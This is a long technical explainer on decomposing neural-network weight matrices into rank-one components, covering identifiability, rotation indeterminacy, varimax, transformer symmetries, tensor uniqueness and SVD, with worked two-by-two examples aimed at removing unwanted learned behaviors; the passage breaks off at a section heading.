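# When a weight decomposition recovers the real units of a learned behavior

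## What counts as a unit of behavior in a network's weights

A trained neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, large matrices of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the network runs. Weight decomposition splits those matrices into simpler parts that add up to the original, in the hope that each part does one recognizable job. One use for such parts is removing an unwanted behavior. If a language model has memorized a private address, or picked up a bad habit in fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), someone who wants to remove that behavior and leave everything else alone has to choose what to subtract from the weights.

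A poorly chosen set of parts can reproduce a behavior even though removing those parts damages the rest of the model. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) made two decompositions of the weights of a small language model that completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". One decomposition used only those two prompts as data. Its parts reproduced the model's answers to both prompts, but removing any of them badly damaged the model's predictions on ordinary text. The other decomposition trained on ordinary text as well. When Vigouroux and Sharkey removed its parts specific to the two prompts, the model lost both completions and its predictions elsewhere hardly changed.

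### Matrices and rank-one components

A weight matrix W receives a vector x of activations, the numbers that earlier layers have produced for the current input, and turns it into Wx. The simplest building block for W is a rank-one component, a matrix of the form u vᵀ. Multiplying it by x gives u(vᵀx). The dot product vᵀx is a single number, the amount of x that lies along v, and the component adds that amount of u to the output. So v is the component's read direction and u is its write direction. A factorization writes the whole matrix as a sum of such components:

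W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

Apart from trivial cases a matrix has infinitely many factorizations, partly because one can rotate the factors without changing the sum.

Subtracting component k changes the layer's output on x by exactly −uₖ(vₖᵀx), so the edit does nothing on an input with no part along vₖ. This is enough to explain the numpy failure. Two short prompts produce activations that cover only a few of the available directions. If a vector w is at right angles to all of those activations, changing a component's read direction from v to v + w leaves its readings on both prompts the same, so the prompts alone don't determine which direction is correct. Ordinary text does have activations along w, so deleting one version of the component has a different effect there from deleting the other.

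Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe a network's parameters as a single vector with no obvious division into parts. Some early researchers interpreted individual weights, which, as *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out, assumes that each weight is a part.

### Three meanings of "unit"

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a part. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that "feature" can refer to in work on network internals: a neuron, a direction in activation space, an entry in a learned dictionary, or a node in a circuit. It attributes this variation to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. For someone who edits weights, "unit" has at least three meanings.

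A unit can be a source in an assumed generative model, where hidden quantities combine by a fixed rule to produce the numbers the analyst sees. For activations, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives this model as h = Dz + ε, where the columns of D are the true features, z gives the amount of each one present, and ε is noise. For weights, the corresponding assumption is that training built the matrix out of separate pieces, which are the units.

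A unit can also be a part that one can ablate, or switch off, independently of the others. Bushnaq and colleagues build on this idea by counting components as unnecessary on a given input if one can switch them off, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the network's output. The combinations matter because two components may push the output in opposite directions and cancel. Removing both then changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output, so both are necessary under this definition.

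A unit can also be a part whose removal changes one behavior and nothing else. This is similar to the ablation meaning, except that the same part is removed for every input, while an ablation test may switch off different components for different inputs.

A small example shows how the three differ. It is adapted from *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organization Apollo Research. A network takes four objects as input: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Its activation for each object is the sum of a color direction and a shape direction, so a blue square gives b + s and a red circle gives r + c. Suppose the four directions are at right angles to each other, and the next weight matrix has four components, each reading one direction.

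An analyst who looks for sources, and prefers the account with the fewest active at once, will settle on four: "blue square", "red square" and so on, because each object then needs one source instead of two. According to the post's prediction, a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild activations from a few dictionary entries at a time, will do the same. An analyst who runs ablation tests will find four different units: blue, red, square and circle. On a blue square, the components for red and circle both read zero, so the analyst can remove either or both.

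Now suppose the behavior to delete is whatever the network does on blue squares only. Deleting the component for blue also alters the output on blue circles. In fact no edit to this matrix will work, because

b + s = (b + c) + (r + s) − (r + c),

and any matrix that gives zero on the other three objects must therefore give zero on the blue square too. In the removal sense this behavior has no unit here at all, and an editor would have to look further on, after some nonlinear step has combined color with shape. Had the unwanted behavior been a response to blue in general, the component for blue would have served perfectly well.

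Conversely, one ablatable component can carry several behaviors. Two components with the same write direction add up to u v₁ᵀ + u v₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, which is also rank-one. If no input uses both, each input needs one component whether or not they are merged, so counting necessary components gives no reason to separate them. In some of their decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of a component taking part in two unrelated computations, one when the activations pointed strongly along its read direction and the other when they pointed against it. They also discuss a theoretical construction that runs 64 circuits through layers 21 neurons wide, in which the circuits merge in groups of eight into eight rank-one matrices. Deleting one of these matrices to remove one circuit would also remove seven others. To discourage such merging, they added a penalty on how often each component is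 needed, though they are not confident that it is the best choice.

### Superposition

Running 64 circuits through 21 neurons relies on superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions. Each feature is stored as a direction, and a space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features must overlap with others. For example, five evenly spaced directions in a plane are 72 degrees apart, so reading along one of them picks up each neighboring feature at 0.31 of its strength and each of the other two at −0.81. The network can still work if few features occur at once and later steps suppress this interference.

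A weight matrix can contain more units than its rank. A matrix that acts on the plane has rank at most two, so two components are enough to rebuild it, but the decomposition that matches the features has five. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore allow more components than a matrix has rows or columns.

Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models. The usual evidence for it is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues caution that this does not prove superposition, since such neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

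### Identifiability

A set of units is identifiable if the stated data and assumptions determine it, up to harmless changes. Reordering the components is harmless, and so is rescaling u and v in a way that leaves u vᵀ unchanged, such as doubling u and halving v or flipping the sign of both. The idea comes from statistics, where a parameter is identifiable if different values always lead to different predictions about the data, so that unlimited data would determine its value. Identifiability depends on the question and its assumptions, not on the algorithm used to answer it.

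A decomposition can give the same answer every time without finding the real units of a behavior. For example, a procedure could split a weight matrix W into its columns and pair each column with the input neuron that feeds it. Every piece is rank-one, the pieces sum to W, and the result is always the same. But whether those neurons mean anything on their own depends on the architecture, and the procedure doesn't test this. Disagreement between runs doesn't prove that the units are ambiguous, because the optimizer may have got stuck in a poor solution. Agreement between runs from different random starts is useful, but it is only one piece of evidence.

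A component that is easy to label is also not necessarily a real unit. Someone might look at the inputs on which a component is active and label it "indentation in CSS code", but Barez and colleagues warn that a coherent human reading does not show that the network's later computation uses the component in that way. A component with a label may not be elementary, either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that dictionary entries from a large sparse autoencoder often break down into combinations of entries from a smaller one. A real unit can also be hard to label. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives the example of a counter in a program's loop, which does a definite job but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. Someone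 who looks only at those would struggle to name it.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured this ambiguity by training networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 sub-networks that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and on average about 536 consistent ways to read each one as a set of logic gates. This gave more than 45,000 explanations that all passed the same test, though most were incompatible with each other. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once lowered the count, with no clear further drop beyond four gates.

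These are toy examples, but the problem seems to persist in larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits that differ in structure but are interchangeable in function, in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in three families of language models, and found that alternative circuits were common when the model had low confidence in its answer and less common when it had high confidence. These results concern sub-networks and groups of neurons, so they apply to weight components only by analogy, and a decomposition that must pass stricter tests might do better. Still, if two circuits can each produce a behavior, deleting one may not remove the behavior.

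### Activations, weights and weight differences

An analyst also has to decide what to decompose. Decomposing activations yields directions in a layer's activation space, and turning those into weights that could be subtracted takes a further step. The Apollo post argues that such directions may describe the data better than they describe the network. Suppose every input is a pair (x, y) that lies on a complicated curve, but the network treats x and y as unrelated. The curve will show up in the activations even though the network doesn't use it. Or suppose ten neurons jointly approximate x². Only one direction in their ten-dimensional space matters, and the next weight matrix determines which one, but an analyst who studies only the activations doesn't look at that matrix.

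Decomposing the weights avoids that gap. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes its parts as vectors in parameter space, which can be subtracted directly from the weights. Activations are still useful evidence because they show which read directions real inputs use.

The weight difference is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before. It is useful for removing an unwanted behavior that arose during fine-tuning, because it contains everything that fine-tuning changed and nothing else. Subtracting all of it restores the old model exactly, but also removes everything else the model learned at that stage. To remove one behavior and keep the rest, an editor has to divide the difference into parts, which is ambiguous in the same ways as dividing any other matrix. The difference also may not contain the whole behavior. If fine-tuning only connected an old ability to a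 new trigger, the difference contains the connection, but the ability is still in the original weights.

### Whether there is one true set of units

Realists hold that a trained network has its own units and that the analyst's job is to find them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that the predictive success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. They argue that a network's success on unseen data would be just as miraculous if its internal representations did not correspond to real structure in the world, and conclude that the network contains an explanation of its own behavior that researchers can extract. The argument gives decent grounds for thinking that something inside the network tracks something real. It gives weaker support for the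 claim that there is only one way to decompose the weights, since a network predicts equally well however an analyst factors its matrices.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) challenge what they call the assumption of the One True Decomposition. They point out that biologists explain a neuron's firing by its ion channels and a behavior by neurons, and that neither level is the real one. The DeepMind post questions whether the world has a natural list of simple concepts for a network to encode, since it is unclear whether "dog" or "greyhound" would count as simple. It also suggests that circuits may be more basic than features, which may only occasionally appear as by-products of what circuits compute.

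Sparse autoencoders return different features when researchers change the training data or the dictionary size, and the two camps interpret this differently. The Apollo post treats the dependence on training data as a defect of the method, because the model "surely has some ground truth set of features it uses". For Williams and colleagues, features that become coarser or finer with dictionary size are a problem only if one already assumes a single correct decomposition. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. Theory does not yet settle the disagreement. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which shares the realists' hope of finding networks' natural divisions, acknowledges that current decomposition methods lack solid theoretical foundations.

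Bushnaq and colleagues take a position between the realist's and the sceptic's. They call components that pass all their tests strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, but add in a footnote that this requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. They do assume modularity, meaning that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms to the same degree on every input. A sceptic who wants to delete a behavior needs that assumption as much as a realist does, because without it there is no separate part to subtract.

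## Why one weight matrix has many factorizations

Even if a network has separate units, an analyst trying to read them off a weight matrix sees only their sum.

To see how much freedom that leaves, put the write directions side by side as the columns of a matrix U, and the read directions as the columns of a matrix V. The sum of the components uₖvₖᵀ is then the product UVᵀ. If there are r components, any invertible r × r matrix L gives another factorization:

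W = UVᵀ = U(LL⁻¹)Vᵀ = (UL)(VL⁻ᵀ)ᵀ

Here L⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of L. Each new write direction is a mixture of the old ones, and the new read directions are mixtures that compensate, so the product stays the same. When r equals the rank of W, this formula covers every factorization into r components, because every set of write directions must span the space of outputs W can produce. With more components than the rank, as superposition requires, the factors can vary in even more ways.

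L has r² entries, so for a matrix of rank 64 there are 4,096 numbers to choose. Giving every read direction length one removes the harmless choices of scale and leaves r² − r numbers, or 4,032. If the read directions must also be perpendicular, L has to be a rotation, possibly with a reflection, and r(r − 1)/2 angles remain, or 2,016. This remaining freedom is called the rotation indeterminacy. If the write directions must be perpendicular too, and no two components are equally strong, only the order and sign of the components are left to choose. The result is the singular value decomposition.

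These constraints come from the analyst, not the network. Neuroscientists use the same kind of product to describe how one brain region drives another, and *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication* (Wu and Pillow, 2025) explains the usual way to choose a single factorization. The output axes must be perpendicular unit vectors, and the signals along different input axes must be uncorrelated in the recorded data. Any other L would predict the output region's activity equally well. Because the rule depends on the recorded activity, the same weights can get different axes when that activity changes.

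### A two-by-two example

Take a matrix with two inputs and two outputs, written row by row:

W = [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]]

Suppose someone built the weight matrix from two planted units. Unit 1 has write direction u₁ = (1, 0) and read direction v₁ = (1, 0), so its matrix is [[1, 0], [0, 0]]. Unit 2 has write direction u₂ = (0, 1) and read direction v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), so its matrix is [[0, 0], [0.6, 0.8]].

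Splitting W by rows recovers both units exactly. Splitting it by columns gives [[1, 0], [0.6, 0]] and [[0, 0], [0, 0.8]], which are also rank-one and also add up to W. (In the formula above, L is W itself.) Either way there is a "component 1", but deleting it has different effects:

| Input | Intact W | Without row component 1 | Without column component 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −0.6), which only unit 1 reads | (0.8, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, −0.48) |
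| (0, 1), which only unit 2 reads | (0, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| (1, 0), which both units read | (1, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) | (0, 0) |

Deleting the row component removes only unit 1. Deleting the column component also removes part of unit 2. On the input (1, 0), it removes unit 2's contribution of 0.6. On (0.8, −0.6), it creates an output of −0.48 where there was none, because the contributions of unit 2's two weights had cancelled and only one remains.

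The row split is correct in this example only because the planted units write along the output axes. Planting the two column components instead would have given W the same four entries, so no calculation on W alone can show which pair is real. The singular vectors of W give another pair.

### A century of rotating factors

Psychologists ran into this problem long before anyone trained a large network. Factor analysis takes a table, such as students' answers to exam questions, and approximates it by a product of two smaller tables. One gives each student's level on a few hidden factors, and the other shows how much each question depends on them. Louis Thurstone, who developed the method in the 1930s, wanted each factor to be a scientifically meaningful category, but an analyst can rotate the factors without changing the fit.

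Thurstone looked for the rotation that leaves as few nonzero entries as possible in each row of the factor table, a pattern he called simple structure. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) describes how he checked for it. He plotted the factors in pairs and looked for two streaks of points running out from the origin, with few points elsewhere. Then he turned the axes by hand until they lay along the streaks. He warned that if the points filled a circle evenly, no placement of the axes would be convincing.

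In 1958 Henry Kaiser turned this into a calculation called varimax. It takes the variance of each factor's squared entries and chooses the rotation that makes the sum of these variances as large as possible. A factor with entries (1, 0) scores well because its squares, 1 and 0, are far apart. A factor with entries (0.71, 0.71) scores zero because its squares are equal, at about 0.5 each.

Varimax became standard in statistical software, although most statisticians thought it had no justification. Anderson and Rubin had shown in 1956 that if the factors follow Gaussian distributions, every rotation fits equally well, so the chosen axes can't be estimates of anything. Rohe and Zeng reply that this objection depends on the Gaussian assumption. By a theorem of James Clerk Maxwell, the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent variables that stays the same under every rotation. If independent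 factors have any other distribution, the data therefore contain some information about their true axes.

Their own result uses kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, which equals 3 for a Gaussian. If the factors are independent and each has kurtosis above 3, then with unlimited data varimax recovers them up to order and sign. They also prove that a variable which is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, has kurtosis above 3, provided its kurtosis exists. So when Thurstone looked for zeros, he was unknowingly checking the condition that makes the rotation identifiable. In a table of 300,000 *New York Times* articles and the words in them, Thurstone's streaks appeared at an angle to the axes of the leading principal components, and varimax aligned them with the axes.

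*Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) takes up how far this holds when the tails are only slightly heavy or there are many factors. Weights present more basic difficulties. In the two-by-two example, an analyst who keeps the write directions perpendicular and applies varimax to them gets the row split, while applying it to perpendicular read directions gives the column split. Four numbers are too few for statistics, but a larger matrix also has two sides to choose from, and it isn't obvious that its rows or columns behave like independent samples of anything.

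The model in Rohe and Zeng also has a third matrix B, which need not be diagonal, between the two factor tables. The two tables can therefore be rotated separately, with B adjusted to keep the product the same. In a weight matrix, a non-diagonal B would mean that one read direction could feed several write directions, so even a correct factorization would not be a list of rank-one components to delete one at a time.

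In factor analysis, too, some ambiguity remains after the rotation is fixed. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) considers the model x = Λξ + ε, where x holds p observed variables, ξ holds m common factors, Λ gives the loadings, and ε is a part specific to each variable. Even if Λ is known exactly, there are m + p hidden quantities and only p observations, so any estimate of a person's factor scores is uncertain and doesn't have the distribution that the model assumes for the true scores. Infinitely many sets of scores satisfy every assumption of the model yet rank the same people differently.

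Suppose there is one factor and each test shares half its variance with it. The best linear estimate from p tests then captures p/(p + 1) of the factor's variance: 50% from one test, 91% from ten and 99% from a hundred. With ten tests, two equally valid versions of the factor can have a correlation as low as 0.82. Peeters shows that the problem vanishes as the number of observed variables grows without limit. The problem affects an analyst who infers hidden sources from noisy activations, but not a component's reading vᵀx, which is an exact number for every input.

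### Which freedoms a transformer has

Besides the many ways to factor one fixed matrix, different weights in a network can compute the same function. When two matrices are applied in sequence with nothing in between, only their product matters, so an invertible L and its inverse can be inserted between them as in the formula above. A nonlinear step between the matrices mostly prevents this.

In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the nonlinear steps with the simplest effect are in the MLP layers. An MLP layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are its neurons. One such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating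 back gives (1, −1) again. So rotating before ReLU and rotating back afterward changes what the layer computes. Reordering the neurons still doesn't change the output, and neither does multiplying a neuron's input weights by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number.

Many recent models use gated neurons, which compute two values from the input, pass one of them (the gate) through a nonlinear function, and multiply the result by the other. According to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), multiplying the other value by a nonzero constant and dividing the neuron's output weights by the same constant still leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged, as long as the gate stays fixed.

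The matrix's place in the network gives a reason to prefer one split of the two-by-two example. If the outputs of W go into ReLU neurons, each row holds one neuron's input weights, which favors splitting W by rows. If its inputs come from ReLU neurons, each column holds one neuron's output weights, which favors splitting it by columns. The four numbers are the same in both cases, so they don't determine the choice by themselves.

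Attention layers leave much more freedom. An attention head moves information between tokens, the pieces of text the model processes. It computes a query W_Q x for one token and a key W_K y for another, and their dot product determines how much information the first token takes from the second. A value matrix W_V and an output matrix W_O determine what information it takes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the four matrices act only in pairs, through the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V. Multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix M and W_K by M⁻ᵀ therefore leaves every dot product unchanged. In a head of dimension 64, this gives 4,096 free parameters for the query-key pair, and the value-output pair has another 4,096.

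Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) show in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that, leaving aside exceptional weights, the only such changes to a standard attention layer are these transformations inside heads and reordering the heads. Fewer changes are possible in models with rotary position embedding, a common method that encodes how far apart two tokens are by rotating pairs of query and key coordinates. The rotation sits between W_Q and W_K, so M has to commute with it. That leaves one rotation and one scale for each pair of coordinates, or 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. Rotary embedding does not restrict the transformations of the value-output pair.

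Trained models seem to end up with different coordinates inside their attention heads. Tran and colleagues retrained the first attention layer of small image and text classifiers from different random starts and measured how much performance dropped partway along the straight line between two sets of trained weights. Matching the order of the heads still left about 40% to 95% of the drop, depending on the task and measure. When they also aligned the coordinates inside each head, only 7% to 12% remained.

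A single row of W_Q therefore has no meaning on its own, and an editor who deletes it removes an arbitrary part of the head. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) avoids the problem by treating the two products as the canonical description of a head. That is sensible, but each product also has many factorizations, so the products don't determine how to split a head that has several functions.

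The residual stream is the running total that connects the layers. Each layer reads from it through one matrix and adds its result back through another. Elhage and colleagues note that the model's behavior stays the same if one rotates everything that layers write into the stream and adjusts every matrix that reads from it to match. All layers have to share this rotation, whereas each head can have its own M. Normalization that only divides a vector by its length is compatible with any rotation, but LayerNorm, a common type, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) therefore allows only rotations that leave the vector of all ones unchanged.

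Unlike L, a rotation of the residual stream doesn't mix components. Each u vᵀ becomes another rank-one matrix, and the angle between the direction one layer writes to and the direction a later layer reads from stays the same. But "coordinate 300 of the residual stream" should have no particular meaning, since the same model could run in any other coordinates.

### Privileged bases

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a basis privileged when something about the architecture, such as an activation function applied to each coordinate, makes its directions special. By this definition, the neurons of an MLP layer form a privileged basis, but the residual stream doesn't have one.

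Trained residual streams have special coordinates. Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any others. If the basis were arbitrary, a large feature should spread over many coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model. They then used kurtosis as a more general test. In an arbitrary basis, each feature points in a random direction, so an activation vector's coordinates should look Gaussian, with a kurtosis of about 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same activations.

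They next looked for the cause. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike didn't remove the effect. Rotating all the weights of a trained model hardly changed its loss, so the trained model doesn't depend on its special coordinates, even with floating-point rounding errors. A model trained with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers performed as well as the original. The extreme values were gone from the stream but appeared in the coordinates the layers used for their calculations. When every read and write had a different rotation, the effect almost disappeared there too.

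That left Adam, the usual training algorithm, as the main suspected cause. Adam scales each weight's update by that weight's own gradient history, so it treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. The 2023 experiments didn't prove that Adam was the cause, but a later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that a 12-million-parameter language model trained with plain gradient descent instead had no privileged basis in its residual stream. This makes the explanation fairly convincing, at least for small models.

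A basis can be privileged because of how a network computes or how it was trained, but its axes don't have to be units in either case. Elhage and colleagues treat a privileged basis as a minimum condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable, and stress that features often don't line up with it. Suppose the planted units in the two-by-two example instead write to both outputs, with u₁ = (1, 1) and u₂ = (1, −1), and each output feeds a ReLU neuron. The first neuron's weight row is then v₁ + v₂ and the second's is v₁ − v₂. The architecture singles out these rows, but an edit that deletes either one removes half of each unit.

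### Why three-way arrays are different

With a matrix, an analyst can mix the write directions and then undo the mixing on the read side. A three-way array usually doesn't allow this. Such an array, or tensor, is a stack of matrices, and it splits into components of the form

Tᵢⱼₖ = Σᵣ aᵢᵣ bⱼᵣ cₖᵣ

Every matrix in the stack is then a weighted sum of the same rank-one components aᵣbᵣᵀ, where cₖᵣ is the coefficient of component r in matrix k.

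If a second matrix contains twice as much of unit 1 as the original W and the same amount of unit 2, it is W′ = [[2, 0], [0.6, 0.8]]. Rescaling the row components can produce both matrices. Rescaling the column components can't, because doubling the first column would also turn the 0.6 into 1.2. We can also calculate the planted write directions directly from the two matrices. They are the eigenvectors of W′W⁻¹ = [[2, 0], [0, 1]], which are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If W′ had contained twice as much of both units, it would equal 2W and add no information.

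Joseph Kruskal found a general condition for uniqueness. Collect the vectors aᵣ, bᵣ and cᵣ as the columns of matrices A, B and C, and let k_A be the largest number such that every set of k_A columns of A is linearly independent, with k_B and k_C defined the same way. The decomposition into R components is unique, up to order and scale, if

k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2R + 2

*Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel, 2025) gives the simplest case, in which A and B have linearly independent columns and no two columns of C are proportional. The example with W and W′ meets these conditions, but the one with W and 2W does not, because its C has proportional columns.

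Under a later, stronger bound quoted by Borsoi and colleagues, almost every decomposition of a 10 × 10 × 10 array into up to 34 components is unique, although each side has only ten dimensions. This is attractive for anyone who expects superposition. A unique decomposition can still be hard to find, because computing one is NP-hard in general, though fast methods exist for well-behaved cases.

A single weight matrix has no third side, but a layer that multiplies activations together does. Consider a layer whose neurons square what they read:

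y = Σᵣ uᵣ(vᵣᵀx)²

Multiplying out the square gives a coefficient Σᵣ uᵢᵣvⱼᵣvₖᵣ for each output i and pair of inputs j and k. These coefficients form a three-way array that can be computed from the layer's inputs and outputs alone. If the array has only one decomposition, the layer's behavior determines its weights. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) uses a network with three inputs, two squaring neurons and two outputs as its running example. The network's weights are unique, up to reordering and rescaling the neurons, if the two read directions are linearly independent and the two write directions are also linearly independent.

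With only one output the guarantee fails. If both neurons have output weight 1, the network computes z₁² + z₂², where z₁ and z₂ are the two readings, and this equals (0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂)² + (0.8z₁ − 0.6z₂)². The rotation indeterminacy is back. In Kruskal's terms, the columns of C have become proportional. Usevich and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a layer with d₀ inputs, d₁ neurons and d₂ outputs, whose neurons raise their readings to the power r:

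r ≥ (2d₁ − min(d₁, d₂)) / (min(d₀, d₁) − 1)

For two neurons, this requires squares when there are two outputs and cubes when there is one. They also prove that a deep polynomial network has only finitely many essentially different sets of weights if each pair of successive layers passes a similar test. Both results hold except in rare cases, such as when two neurons in a layer have the same read direction.

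Bilinear layers, in which each neuron multiplies two linear readings, are closer to the gated neurons of current language models. When the two readings come from separate inputs, each neuron contributes one term aᵢbⱼcₖ and Kruskal's condition applies directly. When both come from the same input x, the layer computes terms of the form (aᵀx)(bᵀx), each of which is a difference of two squares:

(aᵀx)(bᵀx) = ¼((a + b)ᵀx)² − ¼((a − b)ᵀx)²

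Both squares have the same write direction apart from sign, so C has proportional columns and the simple condition fails. The neuron can still be unique as a block. Once an analyst has isolated its product term, the two readings are fixed except for their order and scale.

These theorems show that each neuron's weights can be recovered, which is impossible from a single matrix alone. But if two behaviors share a neuron, a unique decomposition into neurons finds the shared neuron without separating the behaviors.

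## Singular value decomposition and principal component analysis

A single weight matrix has no third side to fix its components, so an analyst who wants one definite factorization has to add a rule. The most common rule is the one behind the singular value decomposition (SVD), with perpendicular read directions and perpendicular write directions:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Every u and v has length one, and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ > 0 are the strengths of the components. Of all inputs of length one, W turns v₁ into the longest output, which has length σ₁ and direction u₁. Repeating this search for the longest output among inputs perpendicular to v₁ gives the second component, and so on.

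Carl Eckart and Gale Young showed in 1936 that the first k components add up to the best rank-k approximation of W, measured by the sum of squared errors over the entries. That error is σₖ₊₁² + … + σᵣ². This result is useful for compressing a model. But the same sum can be split in other ways without changing the approximation, so the result gives no reason to think that component 1 does one job and component 2 another.

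Principal component analysis (PCA) is singular value decomposition applied to a table of data after subtracting each column's average. The first right singular vector is the direction along which the data vary most, the second is the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on.

The components depend on what the analyst decomposes. The SVD of a weight matrix gives matched read and write directions, which an editor can subtract. PCA of a layer's activations does not use the weights, and it gives directions along which the inputs vary but no write directions. An analyst can also flatten several versions of one matrix, such as checkpoints from training, into long vectors and run PCA on them. Each principal component can then be reshaped into a matrix, usually of rank greater than one. The matrices W and W′ from the three-way example differ only in the strength of unit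 1, so PCA on those two returns unit 1. If both units had grown, PCA would have returned a mixture of them as a single component.

### When the answer is unique and when it is right

If the nonzero singular values are all different, the SVD is unique, but its components aren't necessarily the planted units. For the SVD to return the planted units, they must have perpendicular read directions, perpendicular write directions and different strengths. Their sum is then an SVD of W, and since W has only one, the calculation must return them. If two planted read directions aren't perpendicular, the SVD can't return both, because its read directions always are. It also can't return more components than the rank of the matrix, so given five features in a plane, it returns only two directions.

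PCA has similar conditions, but they depend on variance instead of strength. If the blue and red squares and circles from the first section are all equally common, the activations vary by the same amount along two perpendicular directions, blue minus red and square minus circle. PCA may return those two directions or any rotation of them, such as one direction that separates blue squares from red circles and another that separates blue circles from red squares. If squares become more common than circles, regardless of color, the activations vary less along the shape direction, so PCA returns the color contrast first and the shape contrast second. It never returns "blue" by itself, because in these data blue is present exactly when red is absent.

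### The two-by-two example

The running example, W = [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]], fails two of the conditions. Its planted read directions are 53 degrees apart, and both units have strength 1. Its singular values are still different, at about 1.265 and 0.632, so it has a unique SVD:

| Component | Singular value | Write direction | Read direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.265 | (0.707, 0.707) | (0.894, 0.447) |
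| 2 | 0.632 | (0.707, −0.707) | (0.447, −0.894) |

Each write direction mixes both units equally. The first read direction lies halfway between the two planted read directions, and the second lies along the difference between them. As a matrix, the first component is [[0.8, 0.4], [0.8, 0.4]], and deleting it leaves [[0.2, −0.4], [−0.2, 0.4]].

| Input | Intact W | Without SVD component 1 | Without SVD component 2 |
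|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −0.6), which only unit 1 reads | (0.8, 0) | (0.4, −0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) |
| (0, 1), which only unit 2 reads | (0, 0.8) | (−0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) |
| (1, 0), which both units read | (1, 0.6) | (0.2, −0.2) | (0.8, 0.8) |

Either deletion damages both units without removing either one. Each unit still produces half of its proper output and now also disturbs the other unit's output by the same amount.

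Giving the units different strengths would not be enough to fix this. If unit 1 were ten times as strong, the first write direction would come within 4 degrees of unit 1's. But the second read direction must be perpendicular to the first, which would put it 37 degrees from unit 2's. Deleting the first component would then remove unit 1 along with nearly all of unit 2's response to (1, 0).

### Nearly equal singular values

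If two singular values are equal, the SVD doesn't determine their individual directions. The 2×2 identity matrix, for example, equals u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ for every pair of perpendicular unit vectors u₁ and u₂. So an SVD can miss planted units, even perpendicular ones, if they are equally strong.

Nearly equal singular values cause almost as much trouble. The matrix [[1.01, 0], [0, 1]] has components along the two axes. Changing both zeros to 0.005 turns those components by 22.5 degrees. If the first entry were 1.5 instead of 1.01, the same change would turn them by about half a degree. When the angle is small, its value in radians is roughly the size of the change divided by the gap between the singular values. A few more training steps, or storage at lower numerical precision, could therefore change which mixture the SVD returns.

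Components with close singular values span a space that is much more stable than the individual components, provided the other singular values are well separated from theirs. An editor can reasonably delete these components as a block, but has no basis for deleting just one.

### Size in the weights and effect on behavior

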